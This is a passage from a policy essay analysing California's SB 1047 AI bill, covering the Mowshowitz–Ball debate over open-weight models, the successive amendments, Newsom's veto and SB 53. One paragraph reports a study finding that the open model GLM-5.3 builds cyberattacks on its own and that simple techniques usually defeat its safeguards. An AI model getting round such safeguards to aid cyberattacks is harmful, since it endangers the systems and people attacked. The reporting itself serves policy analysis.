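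Mowshowitz assumed that responsibility would at least stay with Meta, but that was doubtful. Llama's training used well under 10^26 operations. If the performance clause did not cover Llama either, neither Meta nor Acme had to take precautions before training or test the model afterwards. The release rules referred to the developer of "the nonderivative version of the covered model", which might have meant Meta, but by then Meta would have published the weights and lost control of them.

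Another critic compared the rule to a ban on selling blank books. The critic imagined a developer who keeps all chemistry out of a model's training, and a user who then fine-tunes the model on chemical weapons manuals. Mowshowitz thought the original developer should be responsible if the fine-tuning is cheap, because that developer had already done the expensive part of building the weapon-maker's assistant. If the extra training costs about as much as the original, he accepted the comparison with a blank book. This distinction is sensible, but the introduced bill did not make it, and he proposed adding it.

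Mowshowitz was confident that no court would hold Meta liable for Acme's work. But if the words are taken literally, as Ball took them, the flaw supports Ball's third step better than anything in his two posts. If there is no limit to the possible modifications, a developer can't rule out any hazard from any open model. Neither man noticed this in February, when Mowshowitz offered the exemption as a reason not to worry.

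### Full shutdown

The bill required a developer that trained a covered model without a safety determination to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". In the spring of 2024, some critics took this to mean shutting down every copy. No company can recall weights that other people have downloaded, so on their reading the clause banned open release. Ball did not rely on this argument.

The claim that the bill would have outlawed open models rested on a misreading, as Mowshowitz explained. The bill as introduced defined a full shutdown as stopping the model, with all its copies and derivatives, on computers "within custody, control, or possession of a person", including rented ones. If the drafters had meant every copy anywhere, they would have had no reason to mention custody or control. But the wording was easy to misread, because they wrote "a person" where they meant the developer, and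 almost every computer is in some person's possession.

In February, Mowshowitz was troubled by the limit that spared open models, which he saw as a gap in the safety rules. By May he called it "extremely important special treatment" for open models, but he still thought it damaged the bill's purpose. He was right on both counts. If a court had ordered a full shutdown after an open release, the developer would have switched off its own servers, but every downloaded copy would have kept running. Better drafting could not have solved this, because requiring developers to stop every copy would have been the ban that critics feared.

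### The later record of open-weight models

Ball's forecast that open models would catch up with GPT-4 came true in five months, while the bill was still before the legislature. On 23 July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reported to be on par with GPT-4 across a variety of tasks. TIME, reporting on a study by the research group Epoch AI, put the delay at about 16 months from the first version of GPT-4. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on a set of difficult coding tasks called WeirdML, also found that Llama took more than a year to catch up. Mowshowitz was right about the models available in February, and right that Meta might be next.

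His list of likely companies went out of date, however. In the timeline of key releases in Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026), every model after Llama 3.1 and up to August 2026 came from a Chinese company (DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, Moonshot AI or Zhipu), except one from OpenAI. Mistral's last entry is from December 2023. Those who argued over start-ups missed a weakness that this shift exposes. The introduced bill had no territorial limit, but California would have found it very hard to collect a fine from a developer in China.

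Ball was also right about efficiency. Epoch AI estimated the training compute of many models and scored them on its own index of general capability:

| Model | Weights | Released | Training operations (estimate) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | closed | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | open | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 141 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | open | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
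| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | open | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

These open models far outscored GPT-4 with less than a third of its training compute and only about a twentieth of the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. Only the performance clause could have covered them. This supports Ball's first step, but it also shows why the drafters wanted the clause, since a rule based on compute alone would have missed all three. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings, models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. With its performance standard fixed at the 2024 level, the law would soon have covered models that people run at home, though some might have qualified for the exemption based on benchmark scores.

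In late 2026, open models still trail closed ones by months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. On 3 December, the best open model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka noted that companies may have reached those scores earlier with models they kept private.

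The gap is wider in cybersecurity, one of the hazards that the bill named. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reported Epoch AI's October finding for Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the strongest open model on its cyber index. The UK's AI Security Institute had measured a lag of four to seven months for two slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

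Mowshowitz's suspicion of benchmark scores has held up fairly well. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Public scores seem to overstate how capable open models are, but a difference of a few months would not have kept those models below a threshold fixed in 2024.

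All this strongly supports Ball's second step, and his third also looks stronger than it did in 2024. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 is strong at building complete cyberattacks on its own and that simple techniques usually defeat its safeguards. Anthropic, which published the work, sells closed models and so has an interest in the comparison. Still, a developer would struggle to certify honestly that it had reasonably excluded a cyber hazard from such a model. The finding supports Mowshowitz's position as much as Ball's, because Mowshowitz thought developers should have to answer for models like this.

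The fourth step remains unsettled. Newsom vetoed the bill, so no court had to decide which safeguards are "reasonable" for a model that anyone can alter, or how much remaining risk would have made releasing it unlawful.

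## From the essay to the veto

Mowshowitz went back to the bill each time it changed substantially. He supported every version, though his reasons shifted. In February he judged the bill mainly by the precautions it required. By August lawmakers had weakened those requirements, and he was defending the bill as "a transparency bill".

### The proposals of May 2024

Mowshowitz published his FAQ after a burst of angry posts about the bill, which followed a disputed claim that the legislature was fast-tracking it. He stood by his February verdict but admitted that he had missed two serious flaws. The bill set no limit on how much a derivative model could be retrained, and it used a criminal with no covered model at all as its point of comparison.

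Mowshowitz proposed that a retrained model should stop being a derivative once the company retraining it had used more than 25 percent of the original training compute, or more than 10^26 operations, whichever was lower. He also wanted the bill to compare what a criminal could do with a model to what the criminal could already do with covered models known to be safe. He repeated both proposals in the Asterisk article but left out the smaller ones, such as raising the $500 million damage threshold with inflation.

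Some of the smaller ones answered particular critics. The AI researcher Quintin Pope cited an FBI figure of about $12.5 billion in cybercrime losses for 2023. He argued that if 5 percent of criminals used the most capable open model, it would play a part in more than $500 million of damage a year, and the bill would ban it even if it made no attack worse. Mowshowitz replied that the bill's cyberattack clause counted only damage from attacks on critical infrastructure, so ordinary fraud did not qualify. He was right about that clause, but the bill also covered other threats "of comparable severity". For those, he suggested stating explicitly that the harm had to be acute and concentrated.

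### What became of the proposals

By 5 June the bill contained something close to both of Mowshowitz's main proposals and indexed the damage threshold to inflation. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, he called the new 25 percent limit on retraining "essentially how I suggested this clause be fixed". The bill did not include his alternative limit of 10^26 operations, which would have mattered only for models originally trained on more than 4 × 10^26 operations.

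The 25 percent rule lasted about two weeks. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June, replaced it with a fixed limit of 3 × 10^25 operations. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists a new version of the bill two days later. In August lawmakers added a second condition, that the retraining cost more than $10 million.

Suppose one company spends well over $100 million training a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. A second company then spends $12 million retraining it with another 4 × 10^25 operations.

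| Version | When retraining creates a new model | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced (February) | Never | Derivative |
| 5 June | Above 25% of the original compute, here 5 × 10^25 | Derivative |
| Late June | At 3 × 10^25 operations or more | New covered model |
| August | At 3 × 10^25 operations or more, costing over $10 million | New covered model |

Under the first two rules, the original developer has to plan for whatever a second company might do to its model. Under the later rules, the second company has to write a safety protocol and test the model itself. The fixed limit is better for the original developer whenever the original model took more than 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so it helps companies that release very large open models.

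The cost condition makes the answer depend on the price of computing power. If the second company waited a year and paid $9 million for the same retraining, it would have no duties as a developer. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), also appears to contain a drafting error. It defines a retrained derivative as one that took no more than 3 × 10^25 operations *and* cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this definition excludes nearly all ordinary fine-tuning, which costs far less. The drafters surely meant the original developer to stay responsible for cheap retraining, as Mowshowitz explained the rule in his August *Guide to SB 1047*.

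The Assembly committee doubted that a limit of this size matched the danger. It cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. It also cited OpenAI's advice that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens, about 65 million times less data. A developer would therefore be responsible for an enormous range of modifications that it could not test. The committee's remedy was to let the Frontier Model Division adjust the limits from 2027. But the worry about open models remained, because a small and cheap modification might still make a model dangerous.

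The second proposal was dropped just as quickly. The 5 June text compared the criminal with someone who lacked a covered model "that does not qualify for a limited duty exemption", which in effect assumed that everyone could use the models certified as safe. The committee then removed both the exemption and the comparison. It saw little sense in exempting some very large models from a bill premised on their danger. It also worried that a robot that stabbed many people might escape the definition, because its maker could just as easily have used a knife.

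The committee replaced the comparison with an exclusion for harm from publicly accessible information. By August this exclusion applied only if an ordinary person could find the information "from sources other than a covered model". For information, the final bill returned to roughly the baseline Mowshowitz had objected to, although a new requirement that the model "materially" enable the harm partly achieved what he had wanted.

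Only inflation indexing reached Newsom in much the form that Mowshowitz had suggested.

### The cost floor

The June amendments also changed which models the bill covered, and this upset Mowshowitz far more than the other changes pleased him. The bill now covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations *and* cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. The amendments removed the clause on similar performance.

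Mowshowitz called this "The Big Flip". Computing power gets cheaper while the dollar threshold rises with inflation, so the models exempt from the law would have grown more capable every year. He cited a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 operations might already cost as little as $70 million.

He consoled himself that the change might not matter much in practice, because anyone who spent only $100 million in 2026 would be behind a company with a bigger model and so could have claimed an exemption anyway. This repeats his February mistake about the benchmark route, since a developer could rely on a bigger model only if that model was itself exempt or manifestly harmless. The committee abolished the exemption later that month in any case.

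With the cost floor, the claim that the bill would burden academics and small start-ups no longer held. The first step of Ball's argument about open models also failed, because the bill no longer covered models that were cheap to train, however well they performed. It would not have covered any of the efficient open models that Epoch AI later scored above GPT-4.

Mowshowitz blamed industry lobbyists and "hyperbolic false claims" for the change. Wiener put it more kindly, saying that his earlier amendments were meant to accommodate the open-source community (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*).

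### The August amendments

For the next round, there is much better evidence of who asked for what. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill if lawmakers amended it. The bill came out of that committee in mid-August with a long list of changes, which Nathan Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, set out for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the sponsors. The main ones were these:

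- Developers now had to take "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that they would prevent catastrophe.
- Developers faced civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety.
- The perjury provision went. Developers would file statements of compliance, subject to existing law on false documents.
- The uniform pricing rule went.
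- The Frontier Model Division went. Its most important duties passed to the existing Government Operations Agency, under an enlarged Board of Frontier Models.
- Developers had to publish their safety protocols, with redactions.

Wiener told Zeff that he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and believed he had addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry. Anthropic (2024) told Newsom on 21 August that the new text was about halfway between the original and its own version, and that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain of this.

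There is less evidence about what prompted individual changes. According to the *Guide*, Anthropic asked for the Frontier Model Division to be removed, and Tyler Cowen and Ball had both warned that a new regulator would look for things to regulate. Calvin attributed the pricing change to feedback from start-ups and larger companies. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained about possible criminal liability, but Calvin did not say whose objection led to the removal of the perjury provision.

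Mowshowitz was glad to see the pricing rule go, having disliked it since February. He regretted the loss of the Division, which he had barely noticed in February, because he thought the government badly needed people who understood frontier models. He found the new limit on penalties "rather scary". He had already thought the original fines too weak, and now a company that ignored its duties would usually face no large fine until something terrible had happened or was about to. Even so, he called the result "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get". He thought its costs had shrunk much more than its benefits, and that the country most needed to know what the companies were doing.

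Critics often objected that the bill was pointless because existing law already made companies liable for harm caused by their negligence. Mowshowitz answered that, if so, the bill could hardly threaten anyone's business, since whatever it forbade was already illegal. His argument is clever but not quite right. Negligence law makes a company pay after somebody is hurt. The bill would also have forbidden a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and the Attorney General could have asked a court to stop the release before any harm occurred. Developers planning to publish a model's weights had good reason to care about this difference.

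### Did Mowshowitz influence the bill?

The 25 percent rule appeared in the bill about a month after Mowshowitz proposed it, but the drafters may not have taken it from him. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had publicly made a similar suggestion by the time the FAQ came out, and the center's Action Fund sponsored the bill. Several critics had also pointed out the flaw. Mowshowitz wrote only that the rule was essentially his suggestion and that he was very happy to see it.

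The people who explained the amendments did not credit Mowshowitz either. Calvin thanked industry, academic and open-source stakeholders in general. The Assembly committee gave its own reasons for its changes and quoted the Chamber of Commerce on two of the problems it was trying to fix. Mowshowitz's name appears in neither document. Anthropic, by contrast, made its requests to the legislature in a formal letter, and Wiener named the company when he described what he had accepted.

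The blog Astral Codex Ten recommended the Asterisk article in May, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and a media advisory from the Future of Life Institute also pointed readers to Mowshowitz's writing on the bill. These referrals show that supporters considered him a useful guide to the text, but they are not evidence that he changed the bill.

The firmest evidence that the February essay itself had any effect is Ball's rebuttal, in which he answered it at length and narrowed his claim about open models. Two later amendments also matched complaints in the essay. By April lawmakers had tightened the benchmark route, which Mowshowitz thought developers could game, and in August they dropped uniform pricing. But Calvin credited other people's feedback for the pricing change, and only the timing links the April amendment to the essay. Most of Mowshowitz's February complaints were that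 the bill was too weak, and on those points the legislature mostly weakened it further.

### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed the amended version on 28 August by 48 to 16, and the Senate agreed to it the next day by 30 to 9, according to the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. So the bill attracted more opposition in the Senate after lawmakers weakened it. The public still favoured it by 62 percent to 25 percent in a poll by the AI Policy Institute, with wording that Ball had helped to make neutral.

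In his veto message, Newsom mainly objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, such as whether they relied on it for critical decisions or gave it sensitive data. It also, he said, applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

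Mowshowitz did not believe the first complaint. He argued that Newsom would have been even more likely to veto a bill that covered more models. Only weeks earlier, Newsom had said he worried about a "chilling effect" on the industry. Mowshowitz suspected that Newsom was really worried about the industry, had given in to lobbying, or was thinking of his presidential ambitions. The complaint does conflict with Newsom's earlier remark, but Mowshowitz had no direct evidence for any of these motives.

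Whatever Newsom's motives, his complaint had some substance. Mowshowitz had made much the same point in June, when he warned that the models outside the law would keep getting stronger. The clause on similar performance would have dealt with part of the problem, but lawmakers had removed it after critics attacked it as a burden on small developers. Newsom therefore had a reason to think the August text was incomplete, but no obvious reason to prefer no law at all.

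Mowshowitz had a better answer to the second complaint. He argued that once a general-purpose model is public, people can put it to any use, and a list of forbidden uses will not stop a terrorist or a hostile state. Only the developer can take precautions before release. He also expected rules about uses to fall on every small business that deployed AI, as he thought the European Union's AI Act did. Ball shared this fear and had described such a regime in detail, so the two now agreed that the most likely alternative, regulating uses, was dangerous.

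Mowshowitz looked to the markets for evidence that the bill was harmless to industry. On 17 September, after Newsom's remarks about a chilling effect, the odds of the bill becoming law fell from 46 to 20 percent on the prediction market Polymarket. Technology shares did not visibly react then or on the first trading day after the veto. This is decent evidence against predictions that the bill would cripple AI in general. But Ball was worried about open models and small companies, and the share prices of Nvidia and Google are a poor guide to how those would fare.

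A year later, in September 2025, a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53, became law. According to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Wiener's office, it requires the largest AI companies to publish their safety and security protocols and report the most critical safety incidents, protects whistleblowers, and establishes a public computing cluster. It keeps most of what Mowshowitz had come to value in SB 1047, along with the cluster, which he had called a terrible idea. Anthropic endorsed it, contrasting its disclosure requirements with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the earlier bill. The new law neither requires developers to be able to shut a model down nor forbids them to release one that poses an unreasonable risk. After the veto, Mowshowitz had feared that California would turn to regulating the uses of AI instead of the most powerful models, but SB 53 kept the focus on the models.
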